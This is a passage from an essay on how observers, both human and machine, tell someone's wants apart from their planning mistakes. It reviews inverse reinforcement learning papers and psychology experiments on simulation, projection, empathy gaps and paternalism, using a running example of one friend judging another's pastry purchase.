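Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall, because a neural network only approximates planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the score for the optimal agent rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They judged that the accuracy lost to approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended combining learning with what is already known about human biases. But the exact planner scored only 8.7% on the noisily rational agent and 71.9% on average, so an approximate planner suited to the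 agent did better than an exact one that wrongly assumed optimality.

Later work has mostly compromised by specifying the general form of a bias and learning the details. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates one benefit of modelling bias with the example of a person standing near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, which reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can therefore learn more from the optimist than from the rational person. But *Human irrationality* also found that an observer who mistakes a systematic bias for noise can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour altogether.

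*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who want the same things but look ahead by different, unknown amounts. It presents two algorithms that learn a shared reward function and a discount factor for each expert. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same strategy to biases that come from limited attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, made in much of this work, that the person's policy stays fixed. Ines changes too, so her memories of how she gave in to cake at fifteen may not describe how she plans now.

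Ines's position is worse than the network's in two ways. The network's labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same agent, whereas hers come from two people. The experimenters also guaranteed that the network's labels were correct, but hers may be wrong. She may still have a great advantage, because she doesn't have to build an approximate copy of a human planner if she can run her own.

### Running the machinery or consulting a theory

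Philosophers and psychologists distinguish two ways Ines could predict what Mara will do. In *simulation*, she imagines having Mara's wants and beliefs, uses her own decision-making to reach a decision without acting on it, and expects Mara to do what she decided. Goldman thought people compare utilities this way. Ines could instead use a *theory*, a set of beliefs about how people decide, which she might have learned, inherited or worked out from her own case.

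*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) illustrates the difference with a rubber ring that slides down a spiral waterslide and shoots off the end. Many people draw a curved path from the slide to the water because their intuitive theory of motion is wrong. Someone who slid a miniature ring down a scale model would see where it lands without knowing any physics.

Simulation would carry over biases that Ines has never noticed, such as a weakness for the smell of bread. But her theory can include only weaknesses that she or her teachers have noticed in someone.

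Simulation runs from wants to actions, but Ines needs to infer Mara's wants from her actions. She has to try out possible wants and keep those that would have led her to do what Mara did. If either a lapse or a real change of wants would have led Ines to buy the pastry, running her own planner won't show which one explains Mara's purchase. She also attributes her own biases to Mara, including a k of 0.2.

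The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that these are the only two plausible accounts of how people predict each other. *Second Thoughts on Simulation* treats them as mutually exclusive, so that evidence against one supports the other. Saxe prefers a mixture in which people need a theory to set up a simulation, for example to know which of their own beliefs to set aside. If Saxe is right, Ines could use her own planner for some questions about Mara and her theory for others.

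### Learning from a blindfold

Experiments show that people begin using their own experience to interpret others in infancy. In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) let 12-month-olds play with an opaque blindfold. When an adult wearing the blindfold then turned towards an object, these infants were less likely to look where the adult was facing than infants without that experience. Meltzoff and Brooks also gave 18-month-olds a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was easy to see through when worn. These children became more likely to follow the blindfolded adult's "gaze".

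Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?*, used both kinds of blindfold to study beliefs. The children watched an actor put on a blindfold while a puppet took away a toy. Children who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards where the actor should falsely believe the toy was, as if expecting her to reach there, but children who had worn the trick one did not. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in great apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance but that some of the apes had been able to see through up close.

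All the children see the same adult in what looks like the same blindfold. Only their own experience differs, so they can't be relying on a rule about how people in blindfolds behave. They learned from that experience what a person can see from inside the blindfold, which they could not have learned by watching.

However, the label concerns what a person can see, not what the person wants. The children learned something about an object and applied it to another person, which they could have done by simulation or by adding a fact to a theory ("that cloth blocks your view"). The gaze-following result is also more secure than results from tests that infer beliefs from where infants look, because laboratories have had mixed results with those tests.

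### Predicting what someone else will choose

Studies of adults come closer to Mara's case. In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of 36 people who repeatedly chose between two pictures. One picture was more likely to pay out, but participants had to learn the odds. Each picture's prize was shown and changed every time. In a second task, participants watched another player and predicted that player's choices. They believed the player was an earlier participant, but it was a computer program indifferent to risk.

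Of the 36 people, 23 were risk-averse when playing for themselves, but only three were when predicting the other player. A follow-up experiment added a risk-averse program, and people's predictions followed that one too. This suggests that people did not simply assume the other player shared their own caution.

Suzuki and colleagues explained this with a model in which the observer estimates the odds that the other player has learned, and corrects the estimate after every round:

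change in estimate = a × (outcome − estimate) + b × (choice − predicted choice)

The model converts the second difference to the same scale as the first, and a and b set how fast the observer learns from each. The first term describes how people learn from their own wins and losses. The second measures how far the other player departed from what the observer expected, so it has no counterpart in the observer's own play. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either alone, and it predicted 93% of participants' choices.

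The brain scans matched this division. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, followed both the first term and people's surprise at their own winnings. Activity in other parts of the prefrontal cortex followed the second term. A review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, cites a meta-analysis that also found that the ventromedial region responds to unexpected rewards whoever receives them. *Decision-Making with Predictions of Others' Likely and Unlikely Choices* reports more separation, with the medial prefrontal cortex active when people made their own decisions and the amygdala active when they predicted other people's. Overlap would be weak evidence for simulation anyway, because someone using a theory about what others value might work out those values in the same region.

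Observers can also reason from tastes they don't share. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) had 43 people watch two agents play three slot machines that dispensed snacks. One agent had similar tastes to the participant and the other had opposite tastes. Participants never saw which snacks came out, but on a third of the trials they played the machines themselves, knowing they would have to eat one of the snacks they won.

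Participants picked their own best machine about equally often after watching either agent, but they made more mistakes about the other two machines after watching the agent with opposite tastes. A model in which participants worked out what each machine contained fitted almost everyone better than one in which they copied one agent's choices and reversed those of the agent with opposite tastes. While participants watched, activity in their dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked the machine's value to the agent, even when it was worth the opposite to them.

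Collette and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, but they taught participants both agents' favourite snacks beforehand. Suzuki and colleagues likewise displayed the prizes. Observers in both studies already knew what the other player wanted and had to infer something else, so neither study shows how much of a stranger's behaviour they would attribute to wants and how much to planning.

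### Passing on a bias without noticing

Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, tested more directly whether people use their own decision process to predict others' choices. They induced a bias in participants and looked for it in their predictions. Participants first made a series of choices between a small sure payoff and a gamble on a larger one. One group saw mostly good gambles and the other mostly poor ones. After a run of poor gambles, a middling one should look attractive. The researchers assumed that people are unaware of this effect. If so, a theory of how others choose would not include it.

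In the first of the two prediction experiments, 266 participants predicted the choices of an average person. Those who had seen poor gambles expected this person to gamble more. In the second, 199 participants predicted the choices of one person described as risk-averse and another described as risk-seeking. The bias appeared again for the risk-averse person but not for the risk-seeking one. The table shows how closely participants' own willingness to gamble matched their predictions.

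| Person predicted | Correlation after good gambles | Correlation after poor gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Risk-averse | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.09 | 0.01 |

This is good evidence that people use their own valuation process for some targets, but a control experiment complicates it. Another 266 people went on choosing for themselves, and their bias was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. It is odd for the bias to be stronger when people use their own valuation process to model someone else than when they choose for themselves. Stuchlý and colleagues explain that people choosing for themselves also tended to repeat their earlier choices, which counteracted the bias.

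The poor gambles may also have changed how large the numbers looked. Someone consulting a theory would then have made biased predictions from the same distorted numbers, without simulating anyone. But the distorted numbers should also have biased predictions for the risk-seeking person, and they did not.

It is unclear why participants treated the risk-seeking person differently. They weren't clearly more likely to simulate people like themselves, so the researchers suggest that a keen gambler may be harder to imagine. If that's right, Ines might use her own planner for Mara on an ordinary evening and a theory when Mara does something Ines can't imagine doing. Because the agents were hypothetical, there were no right answers, so the experiments don't show whether simulating made the predictions more accurate.

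### The argument from error

If people predicted others' behavior by running their own decision-making process, they should be good at predicting irrational behavior, because they would behave the same way themselves. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology: Simulation or Tacit Theory?*, argued that people are often bad at it. One of their examples is psychologist Ellen Langer's experiment on office workers with one-dollar lottery tickets. On average, workers who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 to give it up, while those who had simply received one wanted $1.96. People who are told about the experiment's setup tend not to predict this result.

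Saxe extended the argument to social psychology experiments such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience and Solomon Asch's on conformity. She points out that they are famous because their results surprise us. If we could accurately simulate the participants, we would have predicted the results.

Her main point is that the mistakes go in a consistent direction. A scale model of the slide might give slightly different answers each time, but they would be scattered around the right one. People predicting others mostly expect too much rationality, though they can expect too little when they hold a cynical belief. In one study Saxe describes, the psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married couples how responsible each partner was for good and bad events in the marriage. Spouses tended to claim equal responsibility for both kinds, but they predicted that their partners would claim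 more for the good events and less for the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias. These mistakes match what people believe about minds, so Saxe concludes that people use those beliefs to make the predictions.

Simulationists usually reply that the simulation process works but starts from the wrong inputs. Someone who reads about a lottery isn't holding a ticket she chose, and may fail to imagine what that is like. Saxe accepts this explanation for one common error, in which people assume others share their private knowledge because they forget to exclude it before running the simulation.

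She denies that it covers an experiment with four-year-olds. A child and an adult see a dish of red and green beads, and someone moves one bead into a bag. Only the child knows that the bead is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children answer red. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know. A child who forgot to set aside her own knowledge would say green. Answering red makes sense only if the child believes that people who don't know something always get it wrong.

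*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* disputes this kind of conclusion and offers simulationist explanations for several systematic errors, including adults' excessive generosity and cynicism about other people's rationality. The reply about inputs is hard to refute, because whenever a prediction fails, a defender can suggest something that the observer forgot to imagine, just as a defender of the rational chocolate bidder could always add another taste. The reply becomes testable if it implies that observers with fuller inputs, such as a real ticket in their hands, will predict better. Langer's experiment isn't ideal for testing this, because Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995 that they had trouble reproducing her result.

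Nichols and Stich later softened their position. They noticed that people predict some kinds of thinking well and others badly, and suggested presuming that simulation produces the accurate predictions but not the inaccurate ones. Saxe disagrees because a theory full of useful shortcuts would also be right most of the time.

The philosopher Jane Heal defended simulation by limiting its scope. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, by Stich and Nichols, examines her view that people simulate only the parts of thinking in which one thought rationally supports another. Lapses caused by a smell or a shop's layout fall outside that scope, so failure to predict them is no evidence against simulation. But this defence gives up what made simulation attractive for Mara's friends. They need to use their own minds to see how someone who wants to eat well ends up with a pastry,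 and on Heal's view they could simulate only what follows sensibly from wanting to eat well.

Overestimating rationality would also lead Ines to attribute Mara's behaviour to changing wants too often. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity leans the same way.

### How well Ines knows her own wants

Whether Ines simulates Mara or builds a theory from her own case, she has to start from what she herself wants. Her labels need to be fairly accurate. If she thought the cake was worth 6 to her when it was worth 7, she would calculate a k of 0.4 instead of 0.2 and think she was twice as impatient as she is.

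In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

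The experiment shows that people can sincerely report a reason that played no part in their choice, and that such reports feel the same to them as accurate ones. It doesn't show that the participants had no wants, since they may have preferred one face and then forgotten which. A preference between strangers' faces is also weak and brief, so Ines probably knows more about whether she wants to be healthy than the participants knew about which face they preferred.

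The psychologist Daryl Bem had gone further in the late 1960s. As Saxe recounts, Bem observed that people explaining their own actions often made the same mistakes as people who had only read about those actions. He concluded that there was no need to suppose they had private knowledge. If he was right, Ines uses a theory about people to infer what she wants from her behaviour. Her labels then already contain a planner, and any planner she learns from them will be her own theory.

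People are no better placed to observe their own planners than other people's. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described several common biases to people, who rated themselves as less prone to them than others. So Ines may explain her own lapses by what she wanted at the time, and Mara's by weakness. This damages a theory based on her own case more than it damages simulation, because her planner runs with all its biases whether or not she admits to them.

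Some parts of planning may leave nothing for the planner to notice from the inside. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, discusses a man who stops at his gym on a public holiday and finds it closed. He went because he forgot the holiday, but forgetting a holiday doesn't feel like anything. He learns that he forgot much as an onlooker would, by seeing the closed door.

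Ines can't fix her labels by watching herself more closely, because the theorem applies to her policy too. She has to use introspection to choose among the planner-reward pairs compatible with that policy. If introspection gives her real access to what she wants, she has information that the theorem's observer lacks, and she can learn her planner without contradicting the theorem. But if she is only interpreting her own behaviour, she is relying on a normative assumption, even though it feels like an observation.

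### Pleasure, pain and the sign of the reward

Even if Ines is often wrong about how much she wants things, she seems unable to be wrong about whether a burn hurts. That might be enough to rule out the reversed pair, in which she dislikes everything she appears to like and makes plans to get what she dislikes.

Ines can exclude the reversed pair if she is sure of just one preference, because that pair changes the sign of every reward. If she knows that she would rather not be burned, she can reject any reward function that favours burns, including the exact reverse of her true one. In the two-state world, if the only possible planners are the rational one and its opposite, knowing one preference determines both her planner and her reward function. If any planner is possible, knowing one preference only cuts the possible reward functions from four to two, because she might be acting on her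 wants at the kitchen table and against them at the corner.

Feelings settle the sign of a person's reward only if they are reliably connected to what she wants. If we define pain as whatever a person tries to avoid, then calling burns painful already assumes that her planner avoids low reward. If pain is instead a particular kind of feeling, its connection to wants is a further claim about how people work, and it has exceptions. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed the usual facial signs of enjoyment when they tasted sugar. An animal can therefore like something without being driven to get it, and a reward function might be meant to represent either the liking or the drive.

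Ines may reasonably treat the connection as obvious in her own case, because she feels the pain herself and it more plausibly counts against an option than in its favour. With Mara, she has only the wince, which is part of Mara's behaviour and also fits a reversed Mara who winces at what she enjoys. To rule that out, Ines has to assume that the same expressions come from the same feelings in both of them. She can be fairly confident of this when Mara burns herself, but she should be less confident when Mara cries from eating chillies and then orders a second plate.

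## How well people tell another's wants from mistakes

Most of what Ines wants to know about Mara is harder to work out than a burn but easier than a second plate of chillies. Several experiments have put ordinary adults in Ines's position. The participants watched or predicted people much like themselves, or simple agents with familiar human weaknesses, so a shared architecture should have helped them about as much as it ever can.

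To score an observer's answers, an experimenter has to know what the observed person wanted, and the theorem applies to experimenters too. Some researchers get around this by programming the agent's wants and weaknesses themselves. Others use real people and ask observers to predict choices or prices, which the researchers can check. This tests whether observers know what someone will do, but not whether they know why.

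### Agents built to give in

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a story very close to Mara's evening. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop near the end and eats there instead. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both discount hyperbolically, but only Beth foresees that she would give in if she passed it.

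Alice walked towards a café but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was slightly closer to her starting point. If she had simply wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the closer shop. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to find which of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise best explain a path. For Alice's path, it finds either a lot of noise or a failure of foresight. If her foresight failed, she must prefer the café to the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the shop.

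In the first experiment, 120 people each saw one of the two paths and rated four explanations for it. They knew the agent was well informed about the restaurants, and they had already seen it go to the café on two trips. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as wanting a change or liking a long walk.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's path in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. This time they had seen no earlier trips, and the agent might have been misinformed. They now mentioned temptation less often than tastes or false beliefs. For example, they suggested that Alice might not have known the nearer doughnut shop was open, or might have preferred the doughnuts at the other one, and that Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

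So people who already knew what the agent liked saw a lapse, while people who didn't more often saw ignorance or taste. Mara's friends, who know she plans to eat well, are like the first group, and a stranger in the bakery is like the second. But the first group's knowledge also came from watching the agent. Two trips to the café are evidence of a taste for it only if the agent wasn't making a mistake on those days.

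In the third experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same agent. It ate at a doughnut shop on the first and third trips, and took Beth's longer route to the café on the second. Of these people, 54% concluded that the agent preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error of 7 points includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin of about 14. The result does show that people don't just count choices, since anyone who did would have answered "doughnuts". It also shows that observers with the same evidence, and presumably similar ways of reasoning, can disagree about whether someone's most frequent choice is what she wants.

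Evans and colleagues checked the program against people's answers, assuming that people are experts at reading simple, familiar scenes. Their experiments therefore show that people explain behaviour by systematic weaknesses as well as by noise, which Baker and colleagues' maze experiments could not show. Evans and colleagues did not show that these explanations are correct, and they list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

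### Goals that the agent spoils

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave agents definite goals and paid observers for identifying them. In one task, an agent walked through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once, so an agent that didn't plan ahead could lock itself out for good. In the other task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Observers watched animations of the agents and, at each pause, chose the gem or word that seemed most likely to be the goal.

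The researchers compared these answers with a model of an agent that makes three kinds of mistake. The agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It sometimes does something it hadn't planned, such as dropping a block. In the spelling task, it can also temporarily confuse its goal with a scrambled version of it. The researchers also tested noisy rationality, which allows only for random mistakes.

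In one maze, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. Observers concluded that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would never get there. Under noisy rationality, the red gem becomes a less likely goal at that moment, because an agent that wanted it would have fetched the other keys. The yellow gem becomes more likely, since it is the only one still within reach. An observer who allows only for random mistakes would therefore mistake the agent's bad planning for a desire for the yellow gem.

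The spelling task produced a similar contrast between people and the noisy-rationality model. When an agent trying to spell "pear" stacked "paer", people recognised the misspelling well before the agent corrected it. Under the model, "reap" was the more likely goal because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the animations, the model with several kinds of mistake correlated at 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 observers in the maze and at 0.86 with that of 27 observers in the spelling task. Noisy rationality did slightly better when the agent in the maze only took a few false steps, and it also did well on planning mistakes in the spelling task, which took only a move or two to undo.

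The observers could infer what the agent wanted without understanding its mistake. After each of the last two animations, the researchers asked whether the agent had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. When there was one, people noticed it 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time in the spelling task, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. This fits the idea that Ines can use planning machinery she couldn't describe.

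But these conditions were favourable. The researchers excluded seven of 52 recruits for failing comprehension questions or scoring too few points, which probably makes the remaining observers look somewhat more accurate than people in general. The observers also had a short list of possible goals, and each agent kept the same goal throughout. Most importantly, the mistakes left visible signs, such as a gem behind a locked door or a word with its letters out of order. By contrast, nothing about the pastry Mara carries out of the bakery shows that she made a mistake.

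### Judging the planner when the goal is known

Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Plans or Outcomes*, studied the reverse problem. Their participants knew the agent was looking for a hidden goal in a maze and rated how intelligent it was. Because luck as well as planning affects the outcome in such a maze, the ratings show which of the two observers give credit for.

In three experiments, people gave credit for both good plans and good outcomes. They still distinguished good plans from bad ones when they didn't see how the search ended. The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with their cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it. *Outcome or strategy*, an earlier paper from the same group, found two clusters of observers: one credited an efficient strategy even when it was unlucky, and the other treated a quick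 success as intelligent even when it was an accident.

Suppose Mara takes the route that is usually faster and finds it blocked. One friend thinks she chose sensibly and had bad luck, and another thinks she is hopeless at planning. When she later buys the pastry, the second friend already has what looks like independent evidence that she plans badly. So her friends can start with different planners for her even though they are built alike and have seen the same things. Kryven's participants, unlike Mara's friends, knew the goal and could measure each plan against it.

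### Starting from one's own tastes

When people know little about someone else's wants, they tend to start from their own. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, measured how this affects accuracy. Hungry participants first bid for snacks and chose between them. They then tried to learn which snack in each of 20 pairs an earlier participant had chosen. They saw each pair 30 times and, after each guess, received feedback that was correct 80% of the time.

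The 31 participants in this experiment made more errors about pairs of snacks on which their own taste differed from their partner's. This gap in errors was largest at the beginning but persisted over the last ten rounds, when performance had stopped improving. Participants also answered faster when the answer matched their own taste. In the best-fitting model, their taste had two separate effects. It set their starting guess, which evidence gradually overrode, and it gave the snack they preferred a small initial advantage each time they answered.

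This needn't involve putting oneself in another person's place. A second group of 30 people learned the same kind of answers without knowing that they were anyone's choices, and their own tastes influenced them in much the same way. The first group also took the snacks' popularity into account. Before any feedback, they did better than the second group, apparently because they had some idea of which snacks most people like.

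Knowing which of two snacks is more popular helps a person guess which one someone else prefers. If 70% of people prefer the same snack, which was about the average in this study, then two people picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Someone who guesses from her own taste is right 58% of the time on average, while someone who guesses the more popular snack is right 70% of the time. A person who prefers the less popular snack and guesses from her own taste is right only 30% of the time.

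Tarantola and colleagues simulated each of their 61 participants learning the others' tastes in snacks. Learners who used their own tastes as strongly as real people did beat neutral learners by only 0.69 percentage points on average. Starting from their own tastes helped most on the first round, by up to 7.2 points, and the benefit almost disappeared as evidence accumulated. A very slight benefit remained because when people made mistakes, they tended towards a snack that others were also likely to prefer. When the researchers replaced the real tastes with random ones, relying on one's own tastes did more harm than good.

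Starting from one's own tastes is reasonable when people's tastes are correlated and evidence is scarce. It becomes projection when the other person is unusual, or when the observer keeps relying on her own tastes after seeing enough evidence to know better. Ines can't tell from her own tastes which situation she is in.

Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, studied attitudes closer to planning. They asked 56 adults to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, between safer and riskier lotteries, and between easy and hard squeezes of a hand grip for different payments. Participants then predicted 40 choices of each kind and saw the correct answer after each prediction. They thought an earlier participant had made these choices, but a program generated them. The program applied the predictor's own attitude to one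 kind of choice and a clearly different attitude to another. For the third, it applied the predictor's attitude but sometimes chose at random.

People's own attitudes accounted for between 29% and 38% of the variation in their starting guesses, depending on the kind of choice. Over the first five predictions, they did better when the program shared their attitude. Over the last five, they did equally well with a program that differed from them, so the bias went away in this experiment. This result may differ from Tarantola's because the feedback was always accurate and a single number described the program's attitude, whereas Tarantola's participants had to remember 20 separate pairs from unreliable feedback.

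Devaine and Daunizeau argue that the starting guess is rational. In their model, a person's attitude comes partly from an inborn expectation and partly from experience of what works in a shared environment. My attitude is evidence about yours because we have both been learning about that environment. The best first guess about your attitude is a weighted average of mine and the average inborn one, with more weight on mine if inborn expectations are weak and experience is reliable.

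In the same model, suppose Ines, whose k is 0.2 per day, watches Mara choose between €10 today and €30 in five days. Ines would value the later payment at 30/(1 + 1) = €15 and wait. Mara, whose k is 1 per day, values it at 30/6 = €5 and takes the €10. This surprises Ines, who can explain it either by greater impatience or by a slip. The observer in the model adjusts her estimates of both how impatient the other person is and how reliably that person chooses. But once Ines thinks Mara chooses carelessly, she learns less from Mara's next surprising choice.

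In simulations of 40 choices, the observer's estimate of the other person's attitude levelled off as the true attitude moved further from the observer's starting guess, and the other person's choices seemed increasingly erratic to the observer. Ines could therefore see a consistently impatient friend as moderately impatient and rather careless. This error is largest for the people least like her. It was found in simulated observers, though, and by the end the real participants predicted the program that differed from them about as well as the one that didn't.

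Predicting someone else's choices also changed the participants' own attitudes. When they faced their original choices again, they had moved towards the attitude of the program they had watched, whether it was more or less patient, cautious or hard-working than they were. The evidence was weaker for people who had been more impatient, cautious or lazy at the start, because they shifted about as much after watching a program like themselves. If Ines drifts towards Mara in this way, she becomes a more accurate model of Mara, but her own attitudes are not quite the ones she started with.

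Participants in this experiment could reach about 85% accuracy without deciding whether taking €10 today reflected a preference or weak self-control. A discount rate (k) of 1 predicts the choice equally well either way.

### The same people in different states

Two people can think in the same way and even have the same tastes, yet be in different states when one tries to understand the other. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) created such a difference by randomly dividing students into owners, who received a coffee mug, and buyers, who didn't. Owners gave the lowest price at which they would sell, and buyers gave the highest price they would pay. Each group also estimated the other group's average price.

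People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the *endowment effect*. The first study had 61 students and the second had 43.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' average selling price | $5.40 | $6.37 |
| Buyers' estimate of it | $4.06 | $4.39 |
| Buyers' average purchase price | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Owners' estimate of it | $2.93 | $3.93 |

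Owners and buyers both knew that owners would ask for more than buyers would offer, but they underestimated the difference. In the first study, each side expected the gap between its own price and the other side's to be about two thirds of its actual size. In the second, each expected it to be a little over half.

In the second study, Van Boven and colleagues offered some students $2 for an accurate estimate, and had some estimate the other side's price before giving their own. Neither change made a significant difference. Some students in the first study had learned about the endowment effect in class, from an experiment with mugs, but this didn't help significantly either. Their errors averaged $1.54, compared with $1.17 for the others. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers had not tested what the students remembered.

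Later experiments in the same paper indicate that such errors can cost people money, and that they arise partly because people mispredict how they would value the mug in the other role. Simulationists answer the argument from error by pointing to faulty inputs of this kind. A buyer may imagine being an owner and run her own valuation process correctly, but without the feeling of having something to lose.

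In *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, Frederick (2012) documented another bias, a general tendency to think that other people will pay more for things than they will. This could explain part of the owners' overestimates, but not why buyers underestimated what owners would ask.

Even a perfect guess about the price would not show why owners ask more than buyers offer. Owners may want the mug more once it is theirs. They may want it no more than buyers do but have a bias against giving things up, which could be modeled as part of the planner. Or both sides may be bargaining around what they believe mugs sell for, and then the gap is evidence of neither a new want nor a bias. Van Boven and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, but this doesn't settle whether that sensitivity is part of what people want.

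*Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) describes how hard it is to learn about the psychology of ownership, and how misunderstanding it can lead to hostility and a sense of unfairness. A buyer who expects an owner to ask for $4 and hears $5.40 might blame the difference on greed, and so infer a desire for money that the owner doesn't have.

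Hunger, pain, fear and other strong feelings create similar gaps, which psychologists call *hot-cold empathy gaps*. Van Boven and colleagues cite experiments in which people's present hunger influenced what food they chose for later, even when they should have known how hungry they would be by then. People make the same error about others. In 2003, Van Boven and Loewenstein reported that people who had just exercised at a gym were more likely than people about to exercise to expect lost hikers to suffer more from thirst than from hunger. According to the model in *Changing Places* (2013), a review by Van Boven, Loewenstein and others, people predict another person's feelings by first judging how they themselves would feel in that situation and then judging how the other person differs from them. A hot-cold gap distorts the first judgement.

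Ines has just eaten a large dinner when she hears that Mara bought the pastry, so she is in a cold state. She imagines the smell of bread, finds it easy to resist, and concludes that someone who wanted to eat well would have walked on. She infers that Mara must have wanted the pastry or changed her mind. If Ines had been hungry, she might have called the same purchase a lapse, even though she would have known the same things about Mara and used the same mental process to judge her.

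### Deciding for someone who is impatient

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) came nearest to asking people whether someone else's choice was a want or an error. Some participants, called choice architects, decided which payments other people could choose from, and could remove the smaller, earlier ones. Architects often removed them, even when they could have given advice instead, and believed that the choosers would benefit.

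Economists who study self-control commonly distrust some impatient choices because money available today may tempt people who would prefer to wait if they were deciding in advance. But choice architects also removed impatient options when every payment lay in the future. Suppose the options are €10 in 30 days or €12 in 60 days. Neither option pays out today, so there is no immediate temptation to resist. By the criteria that behavioural economists commonly use, someone who picks the €10 is expressing a taste, and removing the option makes her worse off.

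An earlier version of the paper, *Projective Paternalism* (2019), sets out three motives that architects might have. Here is what each would mean if Ines were deciding what Mara could buy:

- A *behavioural welfarist* acts as a well-informed planner would, and removes the pastry only if buying it would be a mistake by Mara's own lights.
- A *mistakes-projective* paternalist removes the pastry if she herself gives in to pastries and wishes she could resist them.
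- An *ideals-projective* paternalist removes the pastry because she aspires to eat well and wants Mara's choices to match that aspiration.

The third motive explained the architects' behaviour best. They acted as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own ideals. They did not single out the options they wished they could resist. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies, so the pattern is probably not limited to artificial menus of payments.

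This casts some doubt on the idea that a shared architecture lets Ines recognise a lapse. On that view, she sees Mara's purchase as a mistake because she knows the same weakness from her own experience. The architects could have drawn on their own weaknesses, but they relied on a view of how people ought to choose. If Ines judges by her ideals too, she could call Mara's pastry a mistake without ever having been tempted by one. If she had no objection to pastries, she could call it a want even though she had often given in to other temptations.

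The evidence is indirect, because an architect can remove an option without judging it a mistake. The architect might think the chooser sincerely wants the early payment but would be better off without it. But that possibility supports the same doubt about human verdicts. When Ines says Mara "doesn't really want" the pastry, she may be describing Mara's planner or disapproving of Mara's reward function.

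### Why some confusions survive

None of these studies found observers who thought that Alice hated doughnuts and planned to be miserable, or that she wanted nothing at all, but most gave participants no way to give either answer. Participants could choose among gems, words or snacks, and the set-up already implied that the agent was trying to get something. The best evidence is from the second doughnut experiment, in which people wrote their own explanations and nearly all mentioned a taste, a false belief or a temptation. Even there, the scene showed an agent looking for somewhere to eat. The results are compatible with the view that a shared architecture rules out reversed and absent wants, but they would look much the same if the instructions had ruled them out instead.

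Still, there is good reason to expect a shared architecture to rule out only some explanations. Ines has never worked steadily towards what she dislikes, so when she uses herself as a model, she doesn't consider a reversed planner. But she has broken resolutions, changed her mind, misjudged a shop's opening hours and developed a sudden taste for something, and several of these could explain why someone ends up with a pastry. Knowing more about what people like her can do therefore gives her more explanations of Mara's evening to choose between.

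## When observer and observed are built differently

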